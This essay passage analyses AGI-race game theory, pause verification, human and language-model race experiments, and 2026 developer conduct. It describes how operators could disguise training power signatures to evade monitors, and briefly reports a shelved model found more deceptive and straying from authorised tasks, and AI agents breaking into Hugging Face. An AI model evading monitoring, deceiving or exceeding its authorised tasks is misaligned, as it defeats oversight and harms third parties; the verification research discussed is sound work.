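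Fudenberg and Koh prove a limit on how far the firms overshoot the ceiling on average. In the example, this limit applies only when the average delay is below about 0.05 units. The expected overshoot is at most 0.18 units at a delay of 0.01, and at most 0.015 at a delay of 0.001. Since the hazard is 1, the chance of disaster is at most 18% and 1.5% respectively. So a delay short enough to rule out an endless race may still be much too long to guarantee a safe race.

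### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if stopping were in its interest. Suppose instead that some firms never stop, whatever they see. Trust is the probability p that a firm's rival is not one of these firms.

A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74, compared with 1.18 if it races, so it loses 0.44 by stopping. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the firm gains if its rival is willing to stop. Suppose the average delay is 2 units. If the two firms plan to stop together, a firm that stops as planned gets 10, while one that races until it has confirmation gets 5.45. If p is the firm's trust that its rival is willing to stop, stopping is better when p × 4.55 is at least (1 − p) × 0.44, which requires trust of at least 9%. If the rival will stop only after hearing that the firm has stopped, the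 firm gets 3.24 by stopping first, instead of 1.18. This smaller gain requires trust of at least 17%.

| Trust | Equilibria when the average delay is 2 units |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| Above 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, and an endless race between two of them becomes less likely as trust rises |

High trust makes a firm willing to stop, but it doesn't make the rival trustworthy. At 50% trust, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4% in any equilibrium. But if trust of 50% is accurate, there is a 75% chance that at least one firm never stops, in which case disaster is certain.

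When trust is fairly low, faster news of a rival's stop can keep firms from stopping. If trust is 8.3% and the average delay is 4 units, stopping at the agreed time is worth 1.51 and waiting for confirmation is worth 1.42, so willing firms can stop together. If the delay falls to 1 unit, waiting is worth 1.65, so each firm would rather the other stopped first. But stopping first is worth only 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing, so nobody stops. At this level of trust, every equilibrium ends in ruin when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units. Below 0.56, the news arrives fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

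This problem differs from the information hazard that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, which comes from knowing how capable a rival is. Faster news can destroy an agreement only within a narrow range of trust, between about 7% and 12% with these numbers. If the firms discounted the future three times as heavily, the range would be 16% to 27%. Above the range, faster news only helps. In the original example, even instant news can't stop the race if trust is below 4.7%.

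### Prizes, pauses and disagreements about risk

The missing prize matters most for the argument that the AGI race is a one-shot game. In the second example, stopping is worth 10 to B once it has seen A stop. Advancing would add to B's profits at a rate of 5, but the hazard would lower its expected payoff at a rate of 10, so B stops. If a firm racing alone also had a 0.1 chance per unit of time of a decisive victory worth more than 60, that chance would add more than 5, and B would carry on however quickly it learned that A had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore don't show that early news can restrain a race for a prize that large.

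Real pauses are also easy to reverse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. Threats to resume could keep a race going beyond it, but they could also support an agreement to stop much earlier. Each firm would then need to keep watching its rival after the stop to know whether it had resumed.

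The model assumes that the two firms start level and move at the same speed, so it leaves out one of the hardest problems in a real agreement. Only the leader's progress creates danger in the model, so a firm that started behind could catch up at no risk after the leader stopped, and would have a strong incentive to do so. A leader that agreed to stop would therefore have to give up its lead as well as its future progress.

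The proof of the ceiling extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and stop too. But if every active firm adds its own risk, each firm that stops makes the race safer for those that remain, and the ceiling depends on the hazard when only one firm is racing. If that hazard is half the one in the first example, the ceiling rises from 3.5 to 5.2.

The firms in these examples also agree on the hazard, whereas real developers do not. If B thought the hazard in the first example was half what A thinks, B would carry on alone to about 4.4 after A stopped at 3.5. In the second example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.4 instead of 1 would never stop, because 0.4 is below its rate of gain of 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh call firms that never stop "crazy", but a rational firm that was optimistic about the hazard would behave the same way. Evidence about the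 danger could therefore help firms trust each other to stop, as well as make them more cautious.

Finally, stopping may not end the danger, and firms that face it either way have less reason to avoid adding to it. If the hazard stays at the level it has reached, a firm should stop only when its rate of gain is no higher than h′/(r + h), where h′ is how fast the hazard is rising. In the first example h′ is 0.4 × h, so this ratio is always below 0.4. The gain from advancing level with a rival is 0.8, so the firm never has reason to stop and the ceiling disappears.

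### What monitors can detect, and how fast

Anthropic wrote that a pause would be meaningful only if each developer "can verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). The company also conceded that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news of a stop is always correct, while silence could mean either that the rival is still racing or that the news is late. Real monitors instead raise an alarm when they detect training, so inspectors have to infer from silence that a developer has stopped. That silence is good evidence only about the chips the monitor covers.

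At declared sites, detection can be very fast. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a sensor that measures the electric current supplied to a chip. On a test day with 192 bursts of hidden training, it reports a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the first training step and the alarm. Training alternated with the declared work in these bursts, and the test day included none in which both ran at the same time.

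A meter on a whole data centre's power supply is easier to install and protect from tampering. A large training run's power use rises and falls about once a second, as the chips alternate between heavy computation and exchanging results, which uses less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, track this rhythm as it drifts. In their simulations, the method detects at least 96% of training runs within five minutes if the operator doesn't try to hide them. But its false-alarm rate is 1%, so inspectors who checked a site every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day.

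An operator can disguise the rhythm of a training run's power use by varying the amount of work in each step. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hides training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of observation still catches at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power readings, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

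Finding undeclared sites is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalent chips if nobody tries to conceal them. A 10,000-chip site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At a 1,000-chip site, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

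Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. That many chips would provide about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Sales and ownership records could narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. They estimate what each search method could find, but not how long the search would take.

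Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could make it unsafe to exempt small clusters from monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several verification methods.

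More optimistic estimates rely on the industry being concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Plan A, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Plan A argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. But 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, so the argument depends on what a project of that size could achieve while everyone else held back.

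Much of this system has yet to be built. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Better sensors would therefore solve only part of the problem. They can cut the delay at declared sites to seconds or a day, which is probably fast enough for a race that takes years. In the model, doubt about hidden sites is closer to distrust than to delay, and faster sensors at declared sites would not remove it.

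Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt they could accept. According to War on the Rocks, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a nuclear test ban, each side's figure for how much verification it needed was a political judgement rather than a technical finding. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

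## How people, language models and AI developers behave in repeated races

Even perfect monitoring restrains a race only if players respond to what they see and expect their rivals to do the same. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which reports an online experiment on how people respond.

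### People in a race for £2

The experiment put people in pairs, and the main analysis covers 172 of them. Each player ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time, then saw each other's move and who was ahead. A safe move took a company one step forward, and an unsafe move took it one and a half.

If both played safe, each earned 1 point in that round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they were tied, each got 50.

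The winner, or each player in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their own earnings. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe. The loser faced no such risk.

A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who are always safe can expect 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two players who are always unsafe can expect 50 + 18 = 68 points each, multiplied by one minus the maximum risk.

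| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, both players do slightly better if both race. At 60% and 90%, the choice between these two fixed policies is a coordination game.

Players could also change course in the middle of a race, which makes an occasional unsafe move tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step. That player runs only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect 99 points. If the rival responds with one unsafe move, they finish level and can expect 54 points each, less than the 59 each would get if both stayed safe. Retaliation can therefore make an unsafe move unprofitable,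 unless the race ends before the rival can respond.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how often they played unsafe. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often participants played unsafe.

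The researchers added the 10% group later, and 64% of its moves were unsafe. The difference is statistically significant when comparing averages, but not in regressions that account for how each race was going. The lower risk may not explain the difference, because the groups played at different times and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

The findings behind the paper's title are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people tended to copy unsafe moves. Among players whose own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance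 (p = 0.057).

The evidence about players' position in the race is weaker, and it doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had played safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. But this result is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for players' first moves, and the relationship reverses after a player's own unsafe move.

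A threat of retaliation requires players to copy each other's unsafe moves, but copying also spreads racing from one player to the other. In the 60% and 90% groups, players would have earned more on average if everyone had stayed safe, yet more than half their moves were unsafe. Every player saw any unsafe move before the next round and could retaliate, but this wasn't enough to produce restraint.

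The experiment can't show how people would behave in a race whose winner might dominate everyone else. The prize of 100 points was worth only £2, and losers kept the points they had already earned. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do better by losing. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival's every move finishes half a step behind with 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

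In an AGI race, by contrast, a catastrophe could harm the loser as much as the winner. The experiment also ended by chance, regardless of how fast the players moved, so racing didn't bring the finish closer or leave less time to respond.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

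| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on average, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer than people on average, but its figure of 51% was close to theirs.

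Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. This policy makes sense for a player facing a copy of itself, because the payoffs favour mutual racing at 10% and mutual safety at the higher levels. Gemini 3 Flash responded less sharply, with its share of unsafe moves falling from 100% at a maximum risk of 10% to 54% at a maximum risk of 90%. GPT-5-nano's play hardly changed with the risk.

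People also varied more than any single model. The researchers grouped players by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two, so an average over a few models would be a poor substitute for an experiment with people.

Only two small OpenAI models played in larger races. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe moves was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's was 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of players increased, but the study had only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and the payoffs changed with group size.

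Instructions made a much larger difference. In a separate test, the prompt described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that used such a model to make decisions could therefore make it compete cautiously or recklessly by changing a sentence in the prompt.

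It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. The seven models may well understand the game better, but a low rate of unsafe moves isn't by itself evidence of strategic restraint.

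### What developers said and did in 2026

Real developers have much more at stake and have never published their payoffs, but their conduct can still suggest which game they are playing. A developer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would give up none of its lead, while one in a repeated game may hold back as long as its rivals do. A developer may also slow down for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

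At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that competition with China made an enforceable slowdown very hard, but that he and Hassabis could work something out if they were each other's only competitors.

These remarks fit a coordination game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where a player wants its rivals to pause and can promise to join them without meaning it. The speakers risked nothing by making them, since there was no prospect of every country agreeing.

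In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement is good evidence that people inside the companies see slowing down alone as a disadvantage. Slowing down alone would be a disadvantage in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, whether the race was one-shot or repeated.

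In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

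That explanation doesn't depend on what rivals were doing, so the decision doesn't fit either a one-shot or a repeated race particularly well. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, and OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A company can also keep using a model internally after cancelling its release, so the cancellation may reduce its revenue without reducing the lead that would matter in a one-shot race. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

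### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision is a better test because it affected development as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

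Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues during the delay, so the company's progress slips by less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model finds that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

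A developer in a one-shot race could easily accept a three-day delay to keep a rival from stealing its weights, so the delay is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't see the race as one-shot.

The company's second measure could delay it more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress ahead, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the measure would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. Both delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous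 AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Four weeks is about a third of a three-month lead, so waiting that long would be a considerable sacrifice if no rival did the same. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

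A developer might also keep such promises for now and break them near the finish, when retaliation would come too late. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* trusts Amodei not to fake a pause unless superintelligence may be only months away. The commenter argues that breaking his word earlier would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for very little gain. We would expect this behaviour in a race with many rounds before one decisive finish, so a short delay in 2026 can't show what Anthropic would do at the end.

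### Other reasons to slow down

Reputation gives Anthropic a reason to show restraint even if no rival retaliates. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract employees. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This depends on repeated dealings, but the reward comes from recruits rather than competitors, so a company could benefit from restraint even while its rivals raced.

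The same influence can also speed up the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages other developers both to race and to pursue safety. He doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

Delaying training may not have hurt Anthropic much commercially. The company announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors should have sold if they expected the first company to reach AGI to take everything and thought the delay would put Anthropic well behind its competitors. But a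 few hours of trading prove little, and the CEO's essay contained plenty of other news.

Anthropic may also be holding back to encourage regulation. Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards a law that would bind every frontier company, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If such a law passed, Anthropic would no longer be holding back alone. It would also have helped change the race's payoffs, which a company can do even if the race is one-shot.

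Anthropic may also have felt less threatened. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Chinese companies were falling behind as distillation became harder, while OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it down by a similar amount. This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's one-round model, in which the leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger. A third commenter asks whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was due to work on later stages of training anyway, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

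Amodei wants American companies to slow down together, but he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This suggests that he sees the race between companies and the race between states as different games. If OpenAI adopted a waiting period after Anthropic did, or Anthropic dropped its own because nobody followed, that would show companies responding to each other, which would be much stronger evidence of a repeated game than Anthropic's delay alone.

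### Coordination in court and between governments

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

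If the subscribers are right, the companies were already playing a repeated game. Firms can sometimes restrain competition without a formal deal by announcing their intentions, watching each other and responding. But executives would make the same public statements if they only wanted new laws or a better reputation. A lawsuit also doesn't prove that there was an agreement.

The suit may matter more for its effect on the game, because the threat of liability could discourage developers from sharing the information they need to respond to each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Amodei also proposes that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can verify its commitments. This arrangement would make conditional restraint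 easier, but Anthropic has begun it alone and so far has not made its participation depend on its rivals'.

An agreement among American companies would not cover China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

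When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

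An incident channel between the United States and China makes sense only if both governments expect to deal with each other after an accident, so it fits a race with many rounds better than one settled by a single event. But the channel wouldn't show either government that the other had started to race, and neither has publicly accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. They would also have reasons to keep talking even if both believed the AGI race had only one round, such as trade and nuclear weapons.
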